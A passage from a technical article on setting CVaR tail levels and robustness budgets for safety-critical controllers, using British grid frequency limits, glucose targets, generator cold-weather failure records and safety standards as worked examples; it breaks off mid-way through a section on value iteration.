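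Chapman and colleagues use this guarantee for their stormwater pond, but they count a water level exactly at the limit as an overflow and still allow CVaR to equal the limit. The guarantee then fails for a pond that rises to exactly the 5-foot limit in every run, because its CVaR equals the limit but it overflows every time. If reaching the threshold counts as harm, CVaR must be strictly below it.

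For a nonnegative loss, a limit on CVaR also restricts how often much larger losses can occur. If CVaR at alpha is at most z, then at most a share alpha/k of episodes can have a loss of k × z or more, for any k above 1. If more episodes did, they would push the average loss over the worst share alpha above z. With a 60-minute limit on CVaR at 5%, at most 2.5% of days can have two or more hours of low glucose, and at most 1% can have five or more. A chance constraint that allows 5% of days to exceed 60 minutes would permit ten hours of low glucose on all of those days.

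The converse does not hold. In the 1,000-day example, the loss exceeds 60 minutes on 1% of days, but CVaR at the 1% level is 120 minutes. Like VaR, the share of days above 60 minutes would stay the same if the losses on those days were far larger.

A designer can also accidentally lose the severity information through the choice of loss. Chapman and colleagues show that an ordinary chance constraint is a special case of their method, in which each run gets one fixed value if the pond overflows and another if it doesn't. Suppose the loss is 1 for a day with more than 60 minutes of low glucose and 0 for any other day. As long as these bad days make up less than a share alpha, CVaR at alpha is their share divided by alpha. Minimising CVaR at any such tail level therefore gives the same policy as minimising the frequency of bad days, and a ten-hour low counts the same as a 61-minute one. If bad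 days make up more than a share alpha, CVaR stays at 1 until their share falls below alpha, so a learning algorithm gets no signal from smaller improvements.

### Going back from a threshold to a level

The *buffered probability of exceedance* is the tail level at which CVaR equals a given threshold. In the 1,000-day example with a threshold of 60 minutes, the worst 30 days are ten at 120 minutes and twenty at 30, which average 60. The buffered probability is therefore 3%, although the loss exceeds 60 minutes on only 1% of days. If the ten worst days each had ten hours of low glucose instead of two, the buffered probability would be 12%.

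Rockafellar and Johannes Royset introduced this idea in 2010 for the design of structures, under the name buffered failure probability. It can be computed without trying one tail level after another. By the minimisation formula, CVaR at alpha is at most z when some w satisfies w + E[(Z − w)⁺]/alpha ≤ z. Solving for alpha gives

$$\mathrm{bPOE}_z(Z)=\min_{w<z}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-w)^+\big]}{z-w}$$

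for any threshold between the mean loss and the largest loss. At w = 30 the average overshoot is 0.9 minutes, and 0.9/30 is 3%. At w = 0 the ratio is 2.4/60, or 4%, and no other w does better than 3%.

Suppose a limit allows more than 60 minutes of low glucose on at most 2% of days. The example policy meets this limit as a chance constraint, because it exceeds 60 minutes on 1% of days, but fails it as a buffered constraint, because its buffered probability is 3%. The right test depends on whether the people who wrote the limit cared how far the bad days go beyond 60 minutes. The buffered test is always more cautious, and it better reflects their intention when harm grows with the overshoot, as it does for glucose.

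The buffered probability is more cautious than the plain one by a factor that depends on the shape of the tail. If the loss follows an exponential distribution, the factor is e, or about 2.7. For a *power law* of index a, where the share of episodes with a loss above x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, it is (a/(a − 1))ᵃ, which is 3.4 for an index of 3 and 4 for an index of 2. A designer with a plain frequency limit can therefore start with a tail level of about three times the permitted frequency, then compute the buffered probability from the simulator's losses.

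### One day in 20 and one event in 30 years

Britain's grid operator estimates that, under its current policy, the grid's frequency will fall far enough to trigger automatic disconnection of customers about once in 30 years. That is about once in 11,000 days, or a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁵ per day. The customary alpha of 0.05 covers one day in 20, which is about 550 times as many days.

Longer episodes narrow the gap but don't close it. With week-long episodes, one event in 30 years is 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ per episode, and an alpha of 0.05 covers about 80 times as many weeks. For rare events, the tail level has to grow in proportion to episode length, because 5% means one bad day in 20 with daily episodes and one bad week in 20 with weekly episodes.

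Dividing an annual rate by the number of episodes in a year gives the average number of events per episode, even if events cluster. However, clustering affects the chance of at least one event in a year. If events are independent, a return period of 30 years means a 3.3% chance in any one year and a 63% chance of at least one event in any 30 years.

The 0.05 comes from finance. J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics system, which spread the use of VaR in the 1990s, reported the loss that a trading portfolio was expected to exceed on one day in 20. At that level a bank sees about one exceedance a month, which is often enough to check the model against the record. The Basel Committee, which writes capital rules for banks, chose 99% for VaR and later moved to CVaR at 97.5%. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. This is the same buffered conversion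 as before, in which a plain probability of 1% matches a buffered probability of about 2.5%. None of these levels was based on how often harm to a patient or a city is acceptable.

### A very small alpha or a stricter loss limit

Suppose a safety requirement allows more than 60 minutes of dangerously low glucose on only one day in 30 years. The designer can lower alpha until the tail is that rare, or keep a moderate alpha such as 5% and lower the loss limit until days with more than 60 minutes are that rare.

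In the first method, holding CVaR at 60 minutes with an alpha of 9 × 10⁻⁵ guarantees the result directly, as long as the nominal model is right. The matching probability budget is nearly 11,000. A simulation of a million days has only about 91 days in that tail, so CVaR is hard to estimate precisely. The objective also gives no weight to milder days, so two policies with the same worst 91 days score the same even if one has a one-hour low every month.

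With the second method, 50,000 of the million simulated days are in the tail, and the policy has to do better on ordinary bad days as well as extreme ones. But the designer needs to know how far to lower the limit, which depends on how quickly bad days become rarer as they get worse. The table shows both methods for the same requirement.

| Shape of the loss distribution | Alpha, with CVaR held at 60 minutes | Limit on CVaR at 5% |
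|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 26 minutes |
| Power law, index 3 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 minutes |
| Power law, index 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 minutes |
| Unknown, never negative | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 seconds |

The last row uses only the guarantees proved above. At 5%, the alpha/k rule requires a k of about 550, so the limit is 60 minutes divided by 550.

The alpha in the middle column varies by less than a factor of two among the three known shapes, and by a factor of four if the unknown case is included. The limit in the last column varies fivefold among the known shapes and is useless without an assumption about the shape. Using the moderate alpha therefore moves the uncertainty about the far tail from the simulator into a formula for the tail's shape, which is worth doing only when the designer has reason to trust the formula.

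That trust depends on the mild and severe events having the same causes. If a missed snack causes both the 20-minute lows and the two-hour ones, a policy that reduces the short lows will probably reduce the long ones too. If a faulty sensor causes the two-hour lows, a stricter limit on the ordinary tail may leave them as frequent as before. Britain's grid figures show the same pattern.

### Britain's limits on grid frequency

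The British grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency falls whenever supply drops below demand, for example when a large power station trips. After a blackout in August 2019, the grid's security standard began to require a regular assessment of these falls and the cost of preventing them. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) writes the assessment, and the energy regulator Ofgem approves or rejects it. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) estimates how often the frequency will pass each of four levels. Below 49.5 Hz, the frequency is outside the normal statutory range. Operators aim to keep any single large loss of supply from pushing it below 49.2 Hz. At 48.8 Hz, relays begin to disconnect customers automatically, and once the last stage has operated at 47.8 Hz, they have disconnected over half of demand. The fourth level, 50.5 Hz, applies to rises in frequency, and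 NESO expects the frequency to exceed it about once in 79 years.

The main tool in the 2025 edition is a service that injects power within a second of a disturbance, mostly from batteries. NESO calculated what extra amounts of it would achieve:

| Extra fast response | Extra cost per year | Falls below 49.5 Hz | Falls below 49.2 Hz | Falls to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 2.85 a year | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 26 years |
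| 100 MW | £1.61m | 2.56 a year | 1 in 13 years | 1 in 29 years |
| 200 MW | £3.23m | 1.85 a year | 1 in 23 years | 1 in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.84m | 0.5 a year | 1 in 28 years | 1 in 31 years |
| 400 MW | £6.45m | 0.05 a year | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 32 years |

Adding 400 MW of response removes 98% of the frequency falls below 49.5 Hz but only about a fifth of those that disconnect customers. The share of falls below 49.2 Hz that go on to reach 48.8 Hz rises from about 28% with no extra response to 77% with 200 MW, because the extra power prevents the milder falls and leaves the severe ones. A designer who trained a controller to a strict limit on moderate falls would be badly wrong here to expect disconnections to shrink in proportion.

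NESO recommended 200 MW as the best balance of cost and risk. The methodology that accompanies its *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) lists three possible tests: a cap on how often each level may occur, a cap on total cost, and a money value for each event avoided. It adopts none of them as a rule, but the recommendation still implies a value for preventing a fall below 49.2 Hz. The second 100 MW costs about £1.6m a year and prevents about one such fall every 30 years, or £48m per event. The third costs the same and prevents one in about 130 years, or about £200m per event. Stopping at 200 MW makes sense if preventing such a fall is worth between those two figures. But the third 100 MW also cuts falls below 49.5 Hz from 1.85 to 0.5 a year, at little more than £1m each, so someone who cared mainly about those would buy it.

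#### How firm the return periods are

Most of the severe risk comes from simultaneous events, in which two or more large units disconnect at almost the same moment. These events are so rare that their rate is not well known. For the largest of them, NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) derives a rate of about one in 272 years from six years of records, but the model uses one in 30 years as a precaution. Such an event would take the grid frequency below 48.8 Hz even with the extra 200 MW. The estimate of one demand disconnection in 30 years therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed rate, and a designer who derived alpha from it as if it were measured would be relying on a cautious guess.

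Another estimate moved in the opposite direction. After reviewing the events of 2019 to 2024, NESO raised the assumed rate for a smaller class of simultaneous event from one in 20 years to 0.73 a year, a factor of nearly 15. A policy trained on the earlier probabilities with a budget of 10 would not have been protected against this increase. The estimated return period of a fall below 49.2 Hz, before any extra response, dropped from 27 years to about 7, although the grid itself had not changed. For the 2021 edition, the trade news site Current±'s *National Grid ESO issues frequency risk and control proposals following 2019 blackout* gives an estimate for 48.8 Hz of one in 270 years under the policy proposed then. The analysis did not include simultaneous events until the following edition.

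#### The review and the regulator's decision

The same report proposed lowering the system's minimum *inertia*, the energy stored in spinning machines that slows any change in frequency, for an estimated saving of £96m a year. In NESO's model this hardly affects the return periods, because the fast response compensates for the lower inertia. Several companies doubted the modelling, and Ofgem commissioned a review from Keith Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde.

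Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, supports the general approach of weighing cost against probability and impact, and broadly agrees that inertia can fall without undue risk. But he finds that the methodology gives no way to judge what probability is acceptable for each level of impact. The security standard allows frequency deviations outside the normal range only if they are infrequent and tolerable, and it leaves those words to be defined in NESO's report, which Bell concludes doesn't clearly define them. He also questions how NESO estimates probabilities. Its model counts several breakdowns of one unit within 24 hours as a single failure, although each breakdown disturbs the frequency if the unit had come back on before it. Units that fail together often share a cause, such as a short circuit that several of them cannot ride through, so joint failures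 are more likely than they would be if breakdowns were independent.

Ofgem declined to approve the report in December 2025 and asked for more evidence. It approved the report on 28 May 2026, after NESO had explained its assumptions and extended the trial of lower inertia from five weeks to at least ten (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2026). The decision quotes an improvement from one fall below 49.2 Hz every 7.3 years to one every 23 years. The real gain is smaller, because the policy already in force included 100 MW of extra response, for which NESO's figure is one fall every 13 years.

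Ofgem approved the policy and its cost but did not set a maximum rate for any level. A designer training a grid controller to "the British limit" therefore has to treat the return periods as a description of the risk Ofgem has accepted, and expect them to change with the next edition.

These figures grade severity for smaller events, since a fall to 48.8 Hz is worse than one to 49.2 Hz and has its own return period. But once disconnection begins, when severity matters most, an event that cuts off a few per cent of customers counts the same as a national collapse. Bell suggests considering a single measure that gives more weight to the worst outcomes, and CVaR of the demand lost would be one. The wider security standard limits the size of losses, but only for a list of foreseen faults. For example, a fault on a double-circuit line must not cause the loss of more than 1,500 MW of supply capacity,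 or more than 300 MW in bad weather if the tighter limit doesn't cost much.

### Limits on shortfalls, low glucose and equipment failure

Grid planners use a different limit for the risk of having too few power stations. Britain's reliability standard is a *loss of load expectation* of three hours a year, the average number of hours in which supply is expected to fall short of demand. Much of North America plans for one day with a shortfall in ten years. The British standard limits only the average duration of shortfalls, so it is met by three hours every year and also by nine years without shortages followed by one with 30 hours. The CVaR of the yearly hours at 10% would be 3 in the first case and 30 in the second. The standard also counts an hour short by 1 MW the same as an hour short by 10,000 MW. LCP Delta and Frontier Economics' *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*,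 commissioned by the British government, warns that the measure may not capture the new risks in a power system moving to net zero.

The usual limits for glucose are averages over time as well. In 2019, an international panel of diabetes specialists recommended that most adults with diabetes spend less than 4% of the time, about an hour a day, below 70 mg/dL, and less than 1%, about 15 minutes a day, below 54 mg/dL. For older people and others at high risk, it recommended less than 1% below 70 mg/dL. The tighter limit on deeper lows gives some weight to severity. But clinicians usually assess these percentages over about two weeks of sensor data, and 1% of two weeks is just over 200 minutes. A patient who spends three hours below 54 mg/dL in one night, and none on the other 13 days, is within the 1% limit.

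The policy in the 1,000-day example would easily meet the consensus limits, even if all its dangerous minutes were below 54 mg/dL, because it averages 2.4 such minutes a day, or 0.17% of the time. These limits correspond to an alpha of 100% over the assessment period. Any acceptable policy should meet them, but a limit on the worst nights has to come from another source.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, gives numerical bands for such equipment. It defines four *safety integrity levels*. For a function that works continuously or on frequent demand, they are bands of the average rate of dangerous failure:

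| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

For functions needed less than once a year, the bands instead limit the probability that the function fails when called on, from between 1% and 10% at level 1 down to between 0.001% and 0.01% at level 4. All of these bands limit only the frequency of failure. The designer accounts for severity earlier, when analysing the hazard and deciding which level the function needs.

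Even the least demanding band in the table requires a daily failure probability at least 200 times lower than an alpha of 0.05. The figures also don't transfer directly to a learned policy, because they apply to random hardware failures. For software faults, the standard prescribes development methods instead of a failure rate. A harmful dose given because the policy's training never covered the situation is closer to a software fault, so a low rate of such doses in simulation doesn't place the policy in a band.

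ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but sets no acceptable level of either. The manufacturer has to write down its own criteria for acceptable risk before the analysis, including criteria for harms whose probability it can't estimate, and then show that the device meets them.

A pump maker could write such a criterion directly as a tail level. Suppose it decides that a patient may spend more than 60 minutes below 54 mg/dL on no more than one day in 1,000. If simulation suggests a roughly exponential tail, the matching buffered level is about 0.27%, so the maker rounds it to 0.3% and requires CVaR at that level to be at most 60 minutes. The adversary's budget is then 333. By the fourth step of the procedure, whatever the tail's shape, no more than three days in 1,000 can exceed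 60 minutes, about one a year for each patient, and no more than 1.5 in 1,000 can reach two hours. Three days in 1,000 is three times the rate the maker meant to allow, so if it does not trust the exponential shape, it should use an alpha of 0.1% instead. That raises the budget to 1,000 and leaves a third as many simulated days in the tail.

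## Setting the budget from records of real disturbances

The pump maker's tail level of 0.1% assumes that the simulator produces bad days as often as they really occur. If the simulator may understate their frequency by a factor of eta, the maker has to divide the tail level by eta. The main evidence for eta is the record of real disturbances. To estimate eta, the maker chooses the disturbance, fits the nominal model, compares ordinary with stressed periods, and takes the ratio of the two probabilities. The maker then puts an interval around the ratio and either adopts the interval's upper end or justifies a lower value.

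### One generating unit in the cold

Suppose a generating unit fails in 1% of ordinary hours and failed in 8 of the 200 cold hours its operator has on record. To begin with, let an episode be a single hour, so that the hourly budget is also the episode budget.

The disturbance must be one that the simulator can already produce, because no budget raises a zero probability. The operator must also be able to count each occurrence once, so a failure here means the start of an outage, not each hour out of service. *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (Mahmud and Dubey, 2026) reports a median length of 12.7 hours for full outages in cold-weather failures of gas-fired units in New York State. Eight hours out of service could therefore be part of a single breakdown.

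Under the nominal model, the unit has a 1% chance of failure per hour. The operator has to pick the stressed hours by a rule that ignores the failures, such as a temperature cut-off, because adding a mild hour just because the unit failed in it would inflate the ratio of stressed to nominal failure probability. The unit failed in 8 of the 200 cold hours, so the estimated probability is 4% and the ratio is 4. By the alpha/eta rule, a designer who wants a low average over the worst 5% of hours even in the cold trains at a tail level of 5%/4 = 1.25%.

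Eight failures are weak evidence, though. The exact binomial interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, runs from the probability at which eight or more failures would have a 2.5% chance to the probability at which eight or fewer would. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses it for estimated transition probabilities:

$$\left[\,B\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,x,\,n-x+1\right),\;\; B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,x+1,\,n-x\right)\right]$$

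Here x is the number of failures, n the number of hours, 1 − δ the confidence, and B(q; u, v) the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters u and v. With 8 failures, 200 hours and 95% confidence, the interval is 1.7% to 7.7%. The ratio is therefore between 1.7 and 7.7, and the tail level between 2.9% and 0.65%.

This treats the ordinary rate of 1% as exact. If it came from 50 failures in 5,000 hours, the usual approximation for a ratio of two rates gives an interval of 1.9 to 8.3.

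The upper end is the natural default in safety-critical control, because too small a budget leaves customers or patients exposed, while too large a budget mostly costs money. But at 0.65% the tail lies entirely within the 1% of hours in which the unit fails, so training scores the policy only on the costliest two-thirds of failures. The operator can justify a slightly smaller budget by using a one-sided 95% bound on the ratio, which is 7.1, because only an underestimate of the ratio is dangerous.

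### Which hours count as ordinary

The comparison is harder with real records because the ratio depends on which hours count as ordinary. In *Power system resilience against extreme temperatures*, Ekisheva, Claypool and colleagues (2026) examined power stations within 50 miles of a Midwestern airport from 2015 to 2023. The average unit had 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ outages or reductions in output per hour, about a tenth of the rate in the example. They found no significant difference in that frequency across temperatures from roughly 10°F to 65°F, so that range could serve as a data-based definition of ordinary hours. But they also list hours below 19°F among those with significantly more outages, so starting the ordinary range at about 20°F would be more cautious.

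Mahmud and Dubey estimated the hourly chance of a new cold-weather failure starting somewhere in New York's gas fleet. It was about 1% in the middle of the range of cold and demand they observed, and 24% at the worst combination, with a 95% interval of 14% to 36%. Taking the 1% as fixed, the ratio is 24 and the tail level is 0.21%, or 0.14% at the upper end of the interval. The fitted probability in mild hours is practically zero, so a ratio against those hours would be practically unbounded. The study also counted only failures that plant operators attributed to cold or storms. A ratio for all failures would be lower, since ordinary breakdowns would add to both rates.

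A designer can avoid such a large budget by putting the weather into the nominal model. PJM (2023), which runs the largest electricity market in the United States, used logistic regression to model a unit's hourly chance of failure as a function of temperature. If the simulator already produces a 24% failure rate in extreme cold, the budget has to cover only the remaining error. The upper end of 36% is 1.5 times the estimate, which gives a tail level of 3.3% instead of 0.14%. The policy can also learn to prepare when the forecast is cold, instead of preparing equally at all times.

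This works only for causes that the model includes. *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* (Murphy, Sowell and Apt) fits generator failure and recovery to temperature and electricity demand, using 23 years of records from PJM. The weekly average of the model's median simulation correlated at 0.47 with the observed series, compared with 0.15 for the standard method, which uses the same failure rate for every hour of the year. The model's largest underestimates were during the January 2014 polar vortex, when plants ran short of fuel, and Hurricane Sandy, which was not a temperature event.

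### A budget for the hour and a budget for the day

The same record yields a different budget if the episode is a day instead of an hour. We assume that the unit restarts within an hour of each failure, and that failures in different hours are independent given the weather.

| Event in 24 hours | Ordinary day | Cold day | Ratio | Tail level for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 21% | 62% | 2.9 | 1.7% |
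| At least two | 2.4% | 25% | 10 | 0.48% |
| At least three | 0.17% | 6.9% | 40 | 0.125% |

A designer who used the hourly ratio of 4 as the budget for a whole day would overprotect against a single failure and badly underprotect against three. With that budget, the adversary can raise the chance of three failures only to 0.7%, a tenth of the chance on a cold day.

A budget of 4 that renews every hour covers every row, because it lets the adversary set each hour's failure rate to 4%. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of this kind, with the same radius at every step and no cap across the episode. A whole-day budget of 40 also covers the rows, but it lets the adversary raise the chance of failure in one chosen hour from 1% to 40%, which nothing in the record supports.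 That is a much harsher test for a policy that depends on the unit at the evening peak. The designer should therefore base the budget on the ratio for the event that drives the loss. Estimating that ratio directly needs many cold days, and 200 hours is just over eight days.

Cold weather affects many hours together, which suggests dividing the budget differently. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) train robots with one divergence limit on each step and another on the weights of a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. A grid designer could similarly include simulators of mild and freezing days, let the adversary make the freezing ones more likely, and keep a small hourly budget for the remaining error.

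### Regions round many probabilities

A simulator usually has hundreds of estimated probabilities. The designer can put an interval round each, and the adversary may then choose any value inside. The advantage is that the amount of protection follows the amount of data: where the system has never visited a state, *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* allows every possible probability. The disadvantage is that 95% intervals fail one time in twenty each, so a joint guarantee needs wider ones. The same 8 failures in 200 hours support quite different budgets, depending on the guarantee and the assumptions:

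| Upper limit on the cold failure rate | Rate | Budget | Tail level for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, no allowance for error | 4.0% | 4.0 | 1.25% |
| Exact interval, 95% | 7.7% | 7.7 | 0.65% |
| Exact interval, 95% jointly for 100 probabilities | 11.2% | 11.2 | 0.45% |
| Bound on total variation (Hoeffding), 95% | 13.6% | 13.6 | 0.37% |
| Exact interval if failures come in fours | 13.7% | 13.7 | 0.36% |

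The total-variation bound is loose because it allows the same error around a 4% probability as around a 50% one. It is convenient when a step has many possible outcomes, but the exact interval is much tighter for rare failures. The last row treats the record as 50 independent four-hour blocks, two of which contained failures. A designer who ignores this clustering of failures will set the budget too low.

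Separate intervals also let the adversary set every probability to the worst end of its interval at once, which is needlessly pessimistic when the probabilities share a cause. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) instead converts the intervals into one confidence region for the shared parameters. For example, if a single pipe insulation parameter determines the failure rate in ten states, the adversary must choose one value of it for all ten.

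Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, limit the total deviation across all the actions available in a state. This is less conservative than a separate limit for each action, but the best policy may then have to choose actions at random. Grand-Clément observes that random choices are hard to explain to practitioners. A clinician asked to approve a randomized dosing rule has good reason to object.

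### Choosing a radius by validation or by guarantee

For a divergence or Wasserstein budget, the designer chooses a radius, the greatest distance allowed between the adversary's model and the nominal one. The designer can choose it by cross-validation, splitting the records into parts and leaving out each part in turn. At each candidate radius, the designer trains a policy on the remaining parts and scores it on the part left out, then keeps the radius with the best average score.

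A well-chosen radius can lower a controller's cost. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports experiments with radii from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, averaging each controller's cost over 200 trials. As the radius grows, every robust controller at first improves on the one trained directly on the sample, and several then get worse. The best radius depends on the true distribution, which is unknown outside simulation, so in practice cross-validation or held-out data can only approximate the best radius.

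Cross-validation is less reliable when the score is a tail average, because few records determine each score. Splitting 200 records into five parts leaves 40 in each, and the worst 5% of 40 is two records. Cross-validation also takes a lot of computation, because the designer must solve the robust problem once for every combination of radius and part, which means 100 times for 20 radii and five parts. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reduces this to one fully robust solution plus an ordinary one for each part, then tunes how far to move from the ordinary decision towards the robust one.

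The other approach sets the radius large enough that the true distribution lies within it with, say, 95% probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that the computed worst-case cost is then an upper confidence bound on the cost in use. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that this guarantee does not carry over to a radius chosen heuristically. A safety case can't cite the good average performance of a cross-validated radius together with the confidence bound of a guaranteed one.

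Guaranteed radii, however, can be far too large to use. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves a guarantee for quantile prediction with a radius that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records. For the 95% quantile and a single predictor, the leading constant is 19 × 360 × √3, or about 11,800. With 200 records, the radius exceeds 800 in the units of the data. If the data are glucose readings in mg/dL, a radius that large would not exclude any realistic distribution of readings. Reducing it to 1 takes more than 140 million records.

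Calibrating on held-out data is a workable compromise. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests this on a purchasing problem with the loss z + 20(y − z)⁺, which is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for CVaR at 5%. The method selects the radius by how often the computed worst case bounds the loss on held-out batches, not by the lowest validation loss. If no radius on the initial list reaches the target frequency, the method keeps doubling the largest one, up to a limit at which the adversary can produce any distribution. This prevents a short list of small radii from hiding a bad model.

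The radius can also vary with conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius to a predicted high quantile of the forecast error, using one penalty to keep it from growing without limit and another to keep it from collapsing to zero. A dispatcher would get a larger radius ahead of a storm than on a calm day.

### Capping how many components fail

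Another kind of budget leaves probabilities out and limits how many things may go wrong together. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the *budget of uncertainty*, Γ (the Greek letter gamma), in 2004. Each of n uncertain quantities may move anywhere within its own interval, but the design only has to survive Γ of them reaching their worst values together. If the quantities are independent and vary symmetrically round their forecasts, the probability that the design fails is at most

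$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right)$$

Suppose a grid has 100 wind farms, and each may produce up to 20 MW more or less than its forecast. Covering every farm's worst case takes 2,000 MW of reserve. With Γ = 25, the reserve is 500 MW and the chance of a shortfall is at most 4.4%. With Γ = 10, the upper bound on that chance is 61%, which is too high to be useful.

This method needs only a range for each component, so it suits cases with too little data to fit probabilities. Engineers also find "at most 25 farms" easier to discuss than a radius. But the probability bound assumes that the components vary independently and symmetrically. Neighbouring wind farms share their weather, so they aren't independent, and generator failures aren't symmetric because a failed unit can only lose output. In both cases the designer can still use the cap, but the probability bound may not hold.

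Grid operators have long used the simplest form of this budget, the *N-1 rule*, which requires a system of N components to keep working after the loss of any one of them. This amounts to a Γ of 1 for complete failures. The rule is easy to audit because a system of 1,000 components has only 1,000 cases to check, compared with 499,500 for every pair. It ignores how likely each failure is, so a line that trips every month counts the same as one that trips once in a century.

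The protection it gives therefore changes with the weather. Take 100 units that each fail with probability 0.1% in a given hour, about the rate in the Midwestern data, and assume they fail independently. Two or more fail within the same hour 0.46% of the time. If cold multiplies each unit's rate by four, that figure rises to 6.1%, about 13 times as high, while the N-1 rule stays exactly the same. (Shared causes raise it further, as a later section explains.)

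### An interval for sensor error

A size limit such as 10 mg/dL should also be based on data. The designer compares sensor readings with laboratory measurements and takes an interval that contains most of the errors. For any error distribution, the largest of 59 independent errors is at least as large as 95% of all errors, with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 fall in the lower 95% is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Covering 99% of errors with the same confidence takes 299 comparisons.

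The 59 readings need to be independent. A glucose sensor that reads every five minutes produces that many in under five hours, but if it reads high at noon it probably still reads high at one o'clock, so the designer needs 59 different sensors. An interval that covers 95% of readings misses about 14 of the 288 readings in a day. If the policy has to cope with whole days, the designer should record each day's largest error and find an interval for those.

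### Why a guaranteed radius covers only the past

Every confidence statement above assumes that future disturbances come from the same distribution as the records. The interval or radius accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. With 800 failures in 20,000 cold hours, the exact interval for the example unit narrows to about 3.7% to 4.3%, and a designer who followed it would lower the budget from 7.7 to 4.3. But the next winter may differ from all earlier ones, and collecting more records of past winters does not reduce that difference.

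PJM had this problem in January 2014. Its emergency manual used past performance to chart how much generation cold weather might disable. PJM's *Cold Weather Resource Performance Improvement* (2014) reports that failures and unsuccessful starts reached 22% of capacity, about 40,000 MW, which was significantly more than PJM expected. In the Midwestern data, the hourly number of generator and transmission outages during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022 was almost ten times that in other cold snaps, so a narrow interval fitted to those other cold snaps would have excluded Elliott.

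Experiments on robust methods seldom test for this, because the experimenter sets the true dynamics. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), for example, plans with one slip probability, runs the test environment with another, and chooses the radius to include the second, which an operator never knows in advance.

Pooling records from different regions does not solve the problem, because the regions can differ widely. Goggin (2026) testified in March 2026 that at the peak of Winter Storm Fern, 25% of gas-fired generation was out of service in the SPP regional market, 12% in PJM and 7% in MISO. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) proves for its setting that the necessary radius stays above a fixed minimum when differing sources are pooled, and that a method that keeps the sources separate can do better.

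A more realistic estimate treats each storm, rather than each hour, as one observation. The designer fits the model without one storm, measures the ratio in that storm, and repeats this for each storm on record. If the next storm resembles a random draw from the same pool, there is a 10% chance that its ratio exceeds the largest of nine earlier ones. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 storms, and few operators have comparable records of that many. Any allowance for change beyond what the records support is a judgement, and the designer should state it separately. Because successive caps multiply, a statistical budget of 7.7 and a judged allowance of 2 give a total of 15.4, which lowers the tail level to 0.32%.

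Changes in the system can also justify a lower budget. *Generation Outages During Extreme Cold Weather*, from MRO, the body that oversees grid reliability in central North America, reports fewer generator failures in the storms of January 2024, 2025 and 2026 than in Elliott or in Uri, the 2021 storm that caused record power cuts. But the outage rate in ordinary hours can rise. Utility Dive reports that the forced outage rate across North America rose to 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% before, so a model fitted to older data from ordinary hours is already too optimistic.

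An operator who has winterised the example unit therefore needs new records before lowering its budget. If the unit has failed twice in 200 cold hours since the work, the exact interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. The upper end gives a budget of 3.6 and a tail level of 1.4%, which is less cautious than even the old point estimate required.

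## Training a policy at the chosen level and measuring its tail

Once a designer has a tail level, such as the 1.4% for the winterised generating unit, a training algorithm has to find a policy with a low CVaR at that level. The best-known algorithm can fail to do this, and when it does, its estimate of the policy's CVaR is too low. Other algorithms discard most of the episodes they simulate. The designer therefore has to measure the finished policy's CVaR separately, which takes far more episodes than measuring an average.

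### Value iteration with a running tail level

*Value iteration* finds the best action for every state of a system by starting at the end of the episode and working backwards. When the goal is a low average loss, the state alone is enough, because the best action depends only on what can still happen. With CVaR, the best action also depends on how the episode has gone so far. Chow and colleagues therefore add one number to the state, the *running tail level* y, which is the reciprocal of the adversary's remaining budget. For losses, their recursion is

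$$V(x,y)=\min_a\,\max_{\xi}\,\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,\xi(x')\,\Big[\ell(x,a,x')+V\big(x',\,y\,\xi(x')\big)\Big]$$

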